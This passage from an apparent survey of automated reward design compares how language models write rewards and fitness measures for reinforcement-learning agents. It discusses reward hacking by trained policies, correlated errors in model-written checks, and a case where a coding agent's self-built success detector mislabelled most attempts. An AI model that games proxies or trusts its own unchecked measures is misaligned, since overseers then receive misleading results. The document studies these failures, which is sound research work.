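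Their system, LARGE, prompts a language model to write a reward, trains agents on it for 0.2 seconds of simulated traffic, and gives the model the measurements so it can revise the reward. The search stops when goodput exceeds that achieved with a reward written by experts. Casas and colleagues ran LARGE with two language models, and both exceeded that goodput by the third attempt. They then trained new agents on each chosen reward for one second and tested them for 12 seconds, without further learning, while the satellites moved. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over ten runs.

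| Who wrote the reward | Goodput (Mbps) | Delay (ms) | Path stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1,452 ± 132 | 85.7 ± 2.4 | 1.46 ± 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,324 ± 237 | 88.4 ± 2.3 | 1.57 ± 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,410 ± 133 | 85.1 ± 3.0 | 1.49 ± 0.03 |

Both generated rewards beat the experts' goodput in the short search runs but fell about 9% and 3% below it in the longer test. The runs vary so much that chance could explain either gap, but the lead that ended the search did not carry over. Coming within 3% of an expert reward after three attempts is a good result for an automatic method. The results also show that a directly measured F depends on the timing and length of the measurement.

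LARGE used only goodput to decide when to stop, so the longer paths under GPT-5.4's reward did not count against that reward. To combine all three measurements into one F, the designer would have to decide how many megabits per second a millisecond of delay is worth, which she can't determine from the simulator.

### A variable the reward writer never sees

F can use anything in the simulator, while Eureka shows the language model only the code that computes the agent's observations. In an appendix, Cardenoso and Caarls examine the version of Eureka for the simulator Isaac Lab, where the fitness of the four-legged "ant" and the humanoid is the average of

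`self.potentials - self.prev_potentials`

This is the robot's progress towards a distant target since the previous step. But `self.potentials` does not appear in the observation function, so the model has to write a reward without access to the variable used to select the best one. The observation code did compute this variable in the older simulator that Ma and colleagues used, but the calculation was moved elsewhere when the code was reorganised for the new simulator.

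This mismatch does little harm for running, because the observations include the robot's velocity and a model can easily infer that speed matters. It would do more harm if F depended on something the model could not infer, such as a contact force. The mismatch also makes F more work to write. Cardenoso and Caarls had to call internal functions of the simulator to replace the hidden variable with mean forward speed, and they warn that another task might need different functions. A physical robot may have no such variable to read.

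### When there is no F to use

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why a designer may have no usable F. Success may be too vague to define, as when a driving agent should win races "while maintaining good sportsmanship". It may be too complex to put into numbers, as with a humanoid's backflip, which most people can recognise but would struggle to distinguish from a lucky fall with a formula. Or F may exist but take too much work to evaluate, for example because it depends on expert judgement. At three minutes per policy, an expert would need 20 hours to score the 400 candidates that Eureka can generate for a single task.

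In racing, lap time was a simple F that captured the goal when early agents drove alone. Once other cars joined, the designers also had to account for the rules and etiquette of motor racing, which lap time doesn't measure. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues assume that their own system has no F available during the search, and rely instead on judgements about the trained agents.

### Is F any easier to write than R?

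The Gran Turismo paper also argues that designing the fitness measure F may be no simpler than designing the reward. Both require turning an intention into numbers, and a designer who could do that reliably might not need to search for a reward.

The argument is most convincing when the task is about how to move. Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, describe a four-legged robot that should trot forward. It can earn a high reward for forward motion by pulling itself along with its front legs while its hind legs drag. To measure trotting, they multiply scores for staying upright, keeping to the requested speed, coordinating the feet and moving smoothly. Each score needs its own definition and tolerances, so this F is about as elaborate as many rewards.

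People can still disagree about the result. Sadikoglu and colleagues also had a video model rate how well each robot's movement matched the request, on a scale from 1 to 5. A policy trained with Eureka's reward scored 79.6% on the trot metric and 4.67 on the video model's scale. One trained with a reward from Language to Rewards scored 9.8% and 4.61. The second robot may have had one serious fault that the video model missed, or a minor fault that lowered the metric too much, since the metric is a product and one factor near zero brings the whole score near zero.

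However, F has to do less than R, because it only has to score the trained policy. An untrained arm learns almost nothing from the sparse cube reward, but that reward works well as a fitness measure. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that sparse rewards are also harder to hack, and that each extra shaping term gives a policy something new to exploit.

F can also examine a whole run at once, as in the task of never changing direction. It can be slow to compute, because the training procedure calls the reward at every one of perhaps a million steps but uses F only for a few test episodes. The trot metric, a product of four scores, would be a bad reward because it stays near zero until the robot does all four things fairly well, but this is no longer a problem once the robot has finished training.

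But F still has to guide the search, even if it doesn't guide the learner. If all 16 candidates in a round score zero, there is no basis for choosing which one to revise. Faust and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring their humanoid on height. F therefore needs enough detail to distinguish between the candidates that a search is likely to produce, which is much less detail than an untrained agent needs.

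F is clearly easier to write than R when a program can check success, for example from the position of a cube or the amount of data delivered. When it also matters how the agent does the task, most of that advantage disappears, because the designer has to define what counts as doing it well whether the definition goes into F or R. Writing F then saves her only the work of designing terms that the agent can learn from.

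It is easy to overlook that a success check covers only part of a task. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) instructed a humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. The benchmark's success check tests only whether the task's goal was reached, so it accepted a humanoid trained with Eureka's reward that threw the package. Lee and colleagues therefore report an alignment rate alongside the success rate, based on a model's ratings of how well videos match the instruction.

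In fairness to Eureka, the benchmark had no written instructions. Lee and colleagues wrote this one, and F did not require a push. Eureka received the instruction, but its search selected rewards by success alone, so a reward that followed the instruction more closely had no advantage over one that trained the agent to throw the package just as reliably.

### Optimising twice

The fitness measure F and the reward R are both proxies, meaning measurable stand-ins for what the designer wants. Training optimises each policy for its own reward, and the search then selects among the trained policies by F. This selection removes policies that exploit a fault in R but do badly on F. It doesn't protect against faults in F, and tends to favour policies that exploit them.

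A larger search is more likely to find good rewards, but also more likely to find faults in F. Suppose that one candidate reward in 20 trains an arm that exploits a loophole in F and scores 1.0, while the best arm that doesn't exploit it scores 0.9. With 16 candidates, there is a 56% chance that at least one exploits the loophole and is selected. With 80 candidates, the chance is 98%. This can happen even if the language model has no information about the loophole, and revising the selected reward in later rounds will probably preserve the exploit.

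The best-known experiments on this kind of failure predate Eureka and concern the learner rather than the search. For *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to COVID, insulin treatment and an Atari game. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on a separate "true" reward, which stood for the designer's real goal. Then they made the agents more capable, mostly by using larger neural networks, but also through longer training, finer control or better observations.

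In one traffic task, cars join a highway from a ramp. The true goal was to keep commutes short, and the proxy was the average speed of all cars. Agents with small networks let their car merge, which slowed the others slightly, while agents with larger networks stopped their car on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway then no longer had to brake, so average speed rose, but the average commute got longer because the stopped car never arrived. The change came suddenly as the networks grew and was hard to predict from the results for smaller networks.

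The true reward fell in this way for five of the nine proxies and did not fall for the other four. In four of the five cases, behaviour changed suddenly. Pan and colleagues chose the faults themselves, so five out of nine is weak evidence of how often a designer's proxy will fail. Whether a result is a failure can also depend on whose goal counts. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment. Larger networks used more insulin but lowered the risk, which many patients would consider a success.

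Pan and colleagues also checked whether the bad proxies had simply been unrelated to the true reward. In most cases, the two were strongly and positively correlated, even in runs of the trained agents. A designer who checks F against her own judgement on a few ordinary policies may therefore find good agreement and still be disappointed by the winner. A later definition of reward hacking, by Laidlaw and colleagues, takes this into account. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if

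J(π_proxy) < J(π_ref)

where J is the expected true return, π_proxy is the policy that is optimal for the proxy, and π_ref is the reference policy. In other words, optimising the proxy leaves the designer worse off than keeping the policy she started with.

Pan and colleagues sort faulty proxies into three types, which also apply to F. In misweighting, the proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong importance. In an ontological error, the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed to represent short commutes. In a scope error, the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time, as when LARGE evaluated goodput on 0.2 seconds of traffic.

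One possible defence is to use several proxies. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies against a set of plausible proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward. A reward search could similarly score every policy with several versions of F and keep a reward whose policy scores well on all of them. This would help when only some versions share a loophole, but not when all of them leave out the same consideration.

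### What two people saw in the videos

The reward searches in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* offer a more direct test of F, because the researchers watched what the trained policies did. Two of them rated 257 video clips, each showing one episode of a trained policy. They scored completion (whether the robot achieved the task) and, on most of the clips, naturalness (whether it did so in the way they expected), both on five-point scales. They knew the purpose of the study but not which method had produced each clip. They discarded 13 ratings of clips that were impossible to judge, which left 300 ratings.

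The table compares people's completion ratings with the benchmark's score for the same episode, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlations measure how closely people's ranking of the clips matches the ranking by benchmark score.

| Benchmark | Clips | Mean benchmark score | Mean human rating | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
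| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |

On Meta-World, the raters' scores mostly agreed with the benchmark's. The weak correlations on Assistax and HumanoidBench seem to have opposite causes. In Assistax's assistance tasks, success depends partly on contact force. The raters saw an arm in a plausible position and often could not tell whether the tool was touching its target, so they gave higher scores than the benchmark did. The benchmark's scores were probably more accurate in this case. On HumanoidBench, the raters gave lower scores because the benchmark rewarded upright forward movement that they did not regard as walking or crawling.

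Of the 67 humanoid policies, nine received more than 75% of the benchmark's target return, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The humanoids flailed their limbs frantically as they moved. To test whether training alone caused this, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both received a comparable return, so the benchmark's reward is at fault. The researchers' main comparison of search methods scored these tasks mostly by average forward speed. That measure should give rocking in place a low score, but a humanoid that hops while facing backwards might still score well if it moves at the right speed.

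Unnatural movement is sometimes acceptable. The task descriptions generally state the goal but not how to reach it, and some designers prefer this. The prompt in *MLREF* (2026), another reward-writing system, includes an instruction not to assume that behaviour must be smooth, stable or human-like, since surprising movements may succeed. This instruction is reasonable for a simulated arm that lifts a cube.

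The reference reward is much harder to defend as a fitness measure when a robot is assisting a patient. One Assistax policy scored well on the reference reward for scratching an itch, but at one point it pressed on the person's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The policy scored poorly on Assistax's second reward, which is meant to reflect human preferences. A search guided by the reference reward would not have used this better measure, even though it was available in the same benchmark.

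The study is small, as its authors say. Both raters helped write the paper, and only 24 clips have completion ratings from both of them, with a correlation of 0.83. Their naturalness ratings had a correlation of 0.54 on 17 clips, so they often disagreed about what natural movement looks like. HumanoidBench contributed only two tasks, and the interval for Assistax runs from no relation to a strong one. The correlations are therefore rough estimates. The small sample matters much less for the hopping humanoid and the crushed arm, because one example is enough to show that a high score can go with behaviour nobody wanted.

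## Can a language model write the fitness measure?

A human-written fitness measure can be wrong, and a new task may not have one. Since a language model can turn "run forward" into a reward function, it can presumably turn the same words into a score for trained policies. LEARN-Opt, which Cardenoso and Caarls released in November 2025, does both. The designer describes the system and states the goal in a sentence, and the language model writes the rewards, the metrics and the rule for choosing a winner.

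### From a description to a vote

In one test task, a simulated ant with a torso and four jointed legs must run forward as fast as possible. The task description covers the ant's body, its eight motors, the 36 numbers that the policy receives at each step, and the conditions that end an episode, such as the torso dropping too low. The designer writes no scoring formula, and the model receives no source code.

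LEARN-Opt splits the work among several prompts. In the first, the model turns the description into a map that names each entry in the lists of observations and actions. For the ant, one entry is forward speed, another is the angle between its heading and the target direction, and many of the rest are joint positions and speeds.

The next prompt gives the model the map, the description and the goal, with instructions to write eight candidate rewards in Python. A candidate might be the forward speed plus a bonus for staying upright, minus a penalty for motor effort. Automatic tests check that each function runs and returns output of the right shape and type, and the model repairs any that fail.

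LEARN-Opt then trains a policy with each reward and records test runs as tables, with one row per time step and one named column per entry in the map. The evaluation uses only these tables.

Given a planner prompt, the model reasons about what good behaviour would look like and proposes a metric in words, such as average forward speed. Given a coder prompt, it turns this proposal into two Python functions, which together form an analyser. The evaluation function computes the metric from a table, and the ranking function sorts the candidates. Ranking needs its own code because a high number is good for an ant's speed but bad for a drone's distance from its target.

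LEARN-Opt repeats the planning and coding until it has three analysers. One might measure the ant's average speed and another the distance it covers. Each analyser selects the best of the eight candidates by its own metric, and a majority vote decides the winner. The model then receives the winning reward with its metric values and writes eight variations. The search lasts five rounds and uses the same three analysers throughout, so F stays fixed once the model has written it.

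### Ten searches on five tasks

Cardenoso and Caarls tested LEARN-Opt on five tasks in the simulator Isaac Lab: balancing a pole on a cart, hovering a drone, making an ant robot run, making a humanoid run, and opening a cabinet drawer with a robot arm. They ran ten complete searches per task with LEARN-Opt and ten with Eureka, using a small model, GPT-4.1 nano. Eureka used human-written metrics, which LEARN-Opt did not receive.

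They then retrained on each final reward with the seed used in the search and with four new ones. They scored all the results with the human-written metrics. The table gives the ant's mean forward speed and the share of time steps on which the drawer was open. Its "human metrics" rows come from a variant of LEARN-Opt that used the human-written metrics during the search.

| Task | Search | Best of ten, familiar seed | Best of ten, new seeds | Average, familiar seed | Average, new seeds |
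|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Eureka | 7.39 | 7.82 | 5.28 | 5.55 |
| Ant | LEARN-Opt | 8.33 | 8.07 | 6.27 | 5.30 |
| Ant | LEARN-Opt, human metrics | 8.77 | 7.49 | 8.12 | 7.01 |
| Cabinet | Eureka | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Cabinet | LEARN-Opt | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Cabinet | LEARN-Opt, human metrics | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.16 |

The reference rewards that came with the simulator scored 7.04 for the ant and 0.36 for the cabinet on new seeds. LEARN-Opt's best search beat the reference reward on four of the five tasks, all except the humanoid, although its lead on the drone and the cabinet was small compared with the variation between seeds. The average LEARN-Opt search and the average Eureka search both did worse than the reference reward on all five tasks. A designer who runs a single search will therefore probably get a worse reward than the reference.

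Running ten searches means training about 400 policies, and the designer then has to find the best of the ten final rewards. Cardenoso and Caarls chose it with the human-written metrics. They used the same new seeds to choose the winner and to report its score, which inflates that score somewhat. A designer without those metrics can't choose this way. She can't directly compare scores from different searches either, because LEARN-Opt writes new analysers for each search, and one may measure speed while another measures distance. She could have one set of analysers vote on all ten final policies, but the experiments didn't test this. They show that LEARN-Opt can produce a good reward without a human-written F, but not that it can pick that reward out of ten searches.

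The descriptions also supplied part of F. The cabinet description defines the drawer as open when its position exceeds 0.35, the same threshold as in the human-written metric. The pole description defines "upright" as an angle of zero. Eureka received the observation code and the goal of opening the cabinet door, and Cardenoso and Caarls blame the gap between the code and the goal for its near-total failure on this task. Whoever writes the system description still partly defines success, although a sentence is easier to write than working code.

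### What the human metrics added

The variant with human metrics changed nothing else in LEARN-Opt, so it is the clearest test of the generated metrics. The ant's average speed on the familiar seed rose from 6.27 to 8.12, and the standard deviation between searches fell from 2.40 to 0.42. On new seeds the average rose from 5.30 to 7.01, about the same as with the reference reward.

The best search changed much less, and on new seeds it got slightly worse. The human metrics seem to have helped mainly by preventing very bad searches. For example, if eight searches had reached a speed of about 7.5 and the other two about 1.5, the average and the spread would be close to those of LEARN-Opt with its own metrics. Generated metrics may therefore work well most of the time but occasionally lead a whole search to poor rewards.

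The effect varied on the other tasks. The drone's average distance from its target on the familiar seed fell from 0.64 to 0.35, but the humanoid improved only a little and the cabinet hardly at all. The threshold in the cabinet's description may have already led the model to something close to the human metric. The pole's average error on new seeds rose, but by less than the variation between searches.

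LEARN-Opt did about as well as Eureka overall, but this comparison understates how much performance it loses by using generated metrics instead of human ones. When both used human metrics, LEARN-Opt's average ant was much faster than Eureka's on the familiar seed, at 8.12 compared with 5.28. Some of LEARN-Opt's performance must therefore come from its other features, such as the written description.

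Cardenoso and Caarls also tested the vote directly. For each of the ant, humanoid and cabinet tasks, they took 150 random sets of candidate results and checked whether the analysers picked the same winner as the human metric. Agreement rose as they added analysers, up to three, with no significant gain after that, and fell when each analyser used more metrics. The human metric for the ant is speed alone, so adding a metric such as smoothness could make the analysers rank the ants differently. A designer who cares about smooth running might prefer the analysers' choice, but the test would count it as a mistake. The test also counts choosing a close second as the same size of mistake as choosing the slowest ant.

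These results supported using three analysers with one metric each, and they came from tasks that also appear in the main experiments. Human metrics therefore helped tune a system meant to work without them.

### Better models and partial credit

GPT-4.1 nano was a weak model even in 2025, and newer ones can write quite accurate success checks. *SEES* (2026) trains a robot's weakest skills in a simulated kitchen. GPT-5.6 Sol writes each check from the task instruction, the names of the relevant objects, and documentation for functions that query the simulator. The generated checks agreed with the official ones on 95.9% of episodes, and on every episode for 13 of 18 tasks. If each task had the same number of episodes, the checks for the other five disagreed with the official ones about 15% of the time on average, and running more episodes would not fix them.

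A yes-or-no check is easier to write than a measure that can guide a search when every candidate fails. *MEMENTO* (Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the second kind. Its system searches for programs that control a robot directly, so it has no reward to design. The system first records runs of an initial program, and the model writes several evaluators that each score those runs. The system picks the best evaluator by a vote across several language model calls, and the model revises it. After a few rounds, the system freezes the evaluator and uses it for the whole search.

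The final evaluators' scores correlated with actual task success at 0.92 in a Tower of Hanoi puzzle for a robot arm and 0.87 in a set of household tasks. The search solved neither domain with unrevised evaluators. The voters also received the initial program's true success rate, so a person had already defined success, and the model worked out the partial credit. The scores from LEARN-Opt's analysers have no such outside check.

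### One misreading in two programs

A separate F can expose the error when a language model misreads the goal while writing a reward. But if the model also writes F and makes the same mistake there, the trained agent does the wrong thing and gets a high score. For example, the description of the Dexterity task DoorCloseInward wrongly asked for the doors to be opened, which the human-written F could make up for. A system that wrote both the reward and F from that description would train hands to open the doors and report success.

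The ant's description could cause a subtler error. It gives the robot's velocity in the robot's own coordinates and labels the first component as forward speed. An ant that runs in a circle can keep this component high without advancing along the track. If the reward and all three metrics use it, the circling ant will score well on all of them. The description also says that forward means the positive x-direction and lists the angle to the target, so a careful reader could avoid the error. There is no evidence that it occurred in the experiments.

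The map is another possible source of shared error, because both the reward generator and the metric coder use it. If it gives a column the wrong name, both programs will use the wrong quantity. Descriptions do contain such slips. The humanoid's description gives the number of observations as 36, which is the ant's number, and then lists 75.

LEARN-Opt's automatic tests would miss such errors because they check only whether the code runs. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o translated planning problems from plain language into a formal language, a planner could solve 94.4% of the translated problems, but only 24.8% had the right meaning.

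The survey also warns that a check written by a model can share mistaken assumptions with the program it checks. The risk is probably greatest when both come from a single response, as in ARCHIE, which writes the reward and the success criterion together. In Lee and colleagues' system, the reward terms and the scoring are also linked, because both depend on how one model divides the instruction into subtasks.

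One case in the survey shows the damage an unchecked measure can do. A coding agent practising simulated robot tasks had to build its own success detector, which it calibrated on 16 episodes. The detector labelled 699 later attempts as successes, but 91% of those labels were wrong. The agent stored these results as facts and scored 4.6%, while two other runs with the same set-up scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

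Software engineers face the same problem when one model writes both a program and its tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) points out that the program and tests can agree and both be wrong. The paper's experiment did not produce such a case, because the specifications were precise and every program was correct. It did show that writing the tests in a new conversation helps. The programmer model's own tests caught 85% of 46 planted faults, while the same model caught 95% when it wrote tests in a new conversation. A model from another company, also in a new conversation, caught only 85%, but the experiment used a single pair of models, so the second may simply have been the weaker tester.

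LEARN-Opt already has some of this separation, because its planner works from the description and the goal rather than the reward code. But starting a fresh conversation won't correct a mistake in the description.

### What a vote can correct

Cardenoso and Caarls use three analysers because a single one might settle on a poor metric by chance. Voting works well against such random errors. If each analyser picks the right candidate 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three will be right 78% of the time, and a majority of 25 will be right 98% of the time.

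Now suppose that the description misleads every analyser in the same way in 20% of cases, and that each analyser is right in 87.5% of the rest. A single analyser is still right 70% of the time, but a majority of three is now right only 77% of the time, and adding more analysers cannot raise this above 80%.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a general formula for this limit. The variance of the share of correct votes is

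Var = (p(1 − p) / N) · (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where p is each voter's chance of being right, N is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between them. With independent voters, ρ is 0 and the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows. With ρ = 0.5, three voters have two thirds of the variance of one, and even an unlimited number would still have half. Shared errors could therefore explain why LEARN-Opt gained little from more than three analysers, although its agreement test may also have been too small to detect a gain of a few percentage points.

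Three analysers written by one model are likely to share errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) uses the term "self-consistent error" for a wrong answer that a model repeats every time it answers the same question, and tests for it with 15 repeated samples. LEARN-Opt also writes its analysers at a low temperature, which makes the model's output less random. This helps produce reliable code but makes the three analysers more alike.

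Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often failed to select it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models from the same developer. As models improve, they should misread fewer descriptions, but they may become more likely to misread the same ones.

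When the description leaves something out, adding the missing information helps the designer more than adding voters. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) had a model write tests for short programs. Its tests caught 27 of 30 bugs when it was given the full specification as a plain paragraph, but only 2 when it was given just a brief request and told to plan the tests first. Eight combined sets of tests written without the specification still caught far fewer bugs than one set written with it.

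A designer who uses LEARN-Opt could read the three proposed metrics before the search relies on them, which is much less work than writing one. She could also have the model ask questions about anything unclear in the description. In Sion and April's experiment, a model that wrote tests before reading the program raised at least one such question in 91% of runs. For the ant, a useful question would be whether "forward" means along the track or in whatever direction the ant is facing.

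## Can a person or a model judge the trained agents instead?

An ant that runs in a circle can score well on three generated metrics, but anyone who watches it will notice that it gets nowhere. The designer can therefore have a person or a model watch the trained agents instead of writing F. The viewer must then give the search either advice on how to revise the reward or a verdict on which agent did best.

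### Comments in plain language

In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the user only gives advice and doesn't have to pick a winner, because each round has one candidate. GPT-4 writes a reward, and an agent trains on it. The user then sees a video of the agent and its learning curve, but no code, and writes a comment in ordinary language. GPT-4 receives the comment in its next prompt and revises the reward.

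They tried this on a task in which a robot arm had to place one cube on another and let go without disturbing the stack. Some of the starting rewards came from prompts that included an expert's reward for a similar task. Two rounds of comments could raise the success rate for these rewards from zero to one. Rewards written without an example started out worse and improved less, so a comment seems to help most when the reward is already close to working.

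Comments can also clarify the task. GPT-4 wrote a reward for making an ant robot lie down, but the robot lay down the wrong way up. The instruction hadn't mentioned orientation, and the user probably hadn't thought about it until they saw the video. One comment about the torso fixed it. Xie and colleagues played the user in both experiments, so someone less familiar with the system might have written less useful comments.

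Ma and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Eureka to make a humanoid run with a natural gait. A person's comments replaced the automatic training summary, and GPT-4 wrote one reward per round instead of 16. The first humanoid moved forward in squat jumps. After the person asked for running, the next one walked with alternating legs and a very low torso. The third held itself higher but hopped on one foot. GPT-4's next revision discouraged hopping but dropped the penalty for a low torso, and the person asked for the penalty back in the fourth comment. That comment was about the code, so the person needed more than the video to give feedback.

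The hopping may have come from an error in the reward code. GPT-4 had added a term "for alternating leg movements", but the code rewarded the difference between two joint readings at each moment. A humanoid could get this reward by holding one joint bent, without alternating its legs. The person who wrote the comments didn't need to find this error to report the hopping.

Twenty students who were not involved in the research then watched two videos in random order, one of the agent trained with human comments and one of the agent trained on Eureka's best original reward. A large majority preferred the agent trained with comments, even though it ran a bit slower. F was forward speed, so a search guided by F would have chosen the faster agent. But all 20 students compared the same two agents, so the experiment doesn't show how often comments would lead to a better gait.

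This took little human effort, only four short comments during the search and one choice from each student afterwards. But with 16 candidates per round, someone would also have to watch 16 agents and decide which reward to revise.

### People as the fitness measure

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) has people judge the trained agents. The evaluators watch pairs of videos, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the better agent or declare a tie. They also tick boxes for what the agent did well and what it should improve, and the ticked boxes become a written comment for GPT-4.

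The search turns the choices into scores with the Elo system, best known from chess. Every agent starts at 1500. Before each comparison, the formula gives agent A an expected result of

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((σ_B − σ_A)/400))

where σ is an agent's current rating. A's actual result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and its rating changes by 32 times the difference between the actual and expected results. If two new agents meet, the winner rises to 1516 and the loser falls to 1484. If an agent rated 1600 beats one rated 1400, it gains only about 8 points, but if it loses, it drops by 24. Evaluators also compare agents from different rounds, which keeps old and new ratings on the same scale.

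These ratings serve as F in an evolutionary search with 13 populations of rewards. To create a new reward, the system picks a population, favouring those with high average ratings, and selects one or two parents from it. GPT-4 either changes one term of a single parent or combines the best terms of two. The new reward joins the population only if its agent's rating is at least the population's average. Occasionally a reward moves to another population, which spreads good ideas without making all the populations alike.

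Hazra and colleagues tested this on three tasks: driving a simulated car, making a humanoid run and opening a door with a robot hand. They also ran Eureka with the same kind of human judgement. In addition, they ran both searches with a hand-written F and automatic training statistics. A new group of evaluators then compared the best agents from each search. The table gives their final Elo ratings.

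| Source of the reward | Judged during the search by | Driving | Humanoid | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REvolve | People | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve | Hand-written F | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka | People | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka | Hand-written F | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert | – | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

A human driver scored 1586 on the driving task, just above REvolve. With either search, human judgement raised the rating by 46 to 123 points. By the Elo formula, the new evaluators would prefer the agent from the human-guided search about 57% to 67% of the time, a clear but not overwhelming preference. However, ratings that start equal and move in small steps can understate a gap, and each search was run with only two seeds.

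Surprisingly, the human-guided searches also did better on the hand-written F that the other searches tried to maximise. People's rankings had replaced the score and their comments had replaced the feedback, so the comments may explain this result better than the rankings. For the humanoid, the automatic score was little more than average speed, while an evaluator could point out what was wrong with the movement. The version of REvolve that beat the other published methods in BIRD used the benchmark score instead of people, so that result is evidence only for its evolutionary search.

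REvolve takes far more human time than writing a few comments. Ten evaluators each judged 20 pairs of videos per round for seven rounds, for a total of 1,400 judgements per search. If they watched the two videos in each pair one after the other, the viewing alone took 23 to 31 hours. Training took much longer, because each round of 16 driving agents needed about 50 hours on 16 data-centre graphics cards, and seven rounds took more than two weeks.

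### From pairs to a ranking

Elo processes comparisons one at a time, so the final ratings depend partly on their order. The Bradley-Terry model avoids this by fitting all the comparisons at once. It gives each agent a positive strength and assumes that

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

where a and b are the strengths of A and B. The fitting procedure looks for the strengths that make the observed results most likely.

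Suppose a judge preferred agent A to agent B in two of three comparisons and B to agent C in two of three, but never compared A with C. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly, since 4/(4 + 2) and 2/(2 + 1) are both two thirds. The model ranks A first and predicts that it would beat C with probability 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. Strengths of 8, 4 and 2 would fit equally well because only the ratios matter.

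Writing each strength as the exponential of a score gives the formula that R* uses to compare two segments of behaviour. Elo's formula is the same, but on a scale where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

In the model, a single number describes how good each agent is. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, once each, the best fit gives all three the same strength, so there is no winner. Such a cycle could happen if the judge attends to speed in one comparison and to manners in another.

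When the judge compares every pair exactly once, the Bradley-Terry ranking is the same as counting wins. Bradley-Terry is more useful when some pairs were never compared or were compared more often than others.

### A model as the judge in Gran Turismo

The number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 for five agents to 120 for 16. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, who argued that racing has no usable F, therefore had models choose the winner and asked a person only for comments. They wanted an agent that could "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They compared it with GT Sophy, Sony AI's superhuman driving agent for Gran Turismo. Experts had refined GT Sophy's reward over a long time.

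In each round, GPT-4o writes ten rewards, and a filter picks five for training. The agents train for a fifth as long as GT Sophy, or about two days at its usual pace. The system then records each agent in a race and compares all ten pairs of agents.

The judging has two steps, because three minutes of video at ten frames per second is too much for the model to process at once. The system cuts the footage into 15-second clips. GPT-4.1, which can read images, receives a clip of each agent and frame-by-frame data from the game. It describes and compares what the two agents did. A language model then reads all the descriptions for the pair and names the better agent, with no ties allowed. Showing the clips together helps because a mistake in describing one agent does less harm if the comparison is still right.

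A Bradley-Terry model uses the ten verdicts to pick the winning agent. One author watches that agent and writes a comment, which goes into the next prompt along with the winning reward and its training statistics. After four rounds, a new agent trains on the final reward for as long as GT Sophy did.

To see what each part contributed, the researchers ran ten searches with each of three versions of the system. The first was the full system. The second, like Text2Reward, wrote and trained a single reward per round and relied on the person's comments. The third kept the five agents and the model's choice of winner but replaced the person's comment with a description written by a language model.

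The final agents started last in test races against 19 cars driven by the game's built-in AI. An agent failed if it spent more time in contact with other cars, or more time off the track, than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

| Version | Met the conduct limits | Finished higher than GT Sophy on average |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
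| Five rewards per round, no human comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The human comments clearly helped. If they had no effect on conduct, results as lopsided as ten and three would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand. The benefit of training five agents and letting a model choose is less certain. A difference of three to one in beating GT Sophy would occur by chance more than half the time, and the full system also trained five times as many agents during the search.

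Both versions with five agents used a model to choose the winner and differed in the advice given to the reward writer, so the poor conduct without human comments doesn't mean that the model chose badly. The prompt for the automatic description told the model to stay objective and not to judge any behaviour as good or bad. The experiment therefore compared a person's criticism with a neutral summary, and a model asked to criticise might have closed some of the gap. The person may also have had an advantage, since an author who knew the project might have paid particular attention to collisions and shortcuts.

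With only five agents per round, the model judge doesn't save much human time, because a person could watch three minutes of each agent in a quarter of an hour. The saving would matter more with 80 agents, or if a fair judgement required watching the whole race, which can last half an hour.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues also asked the system for an agent that races in reverse and one that drifts as much as possible. No one had a reward for either behavior, but a single search was enough for each. People judged the results by eye, so we don't know how close they are to the best possible.

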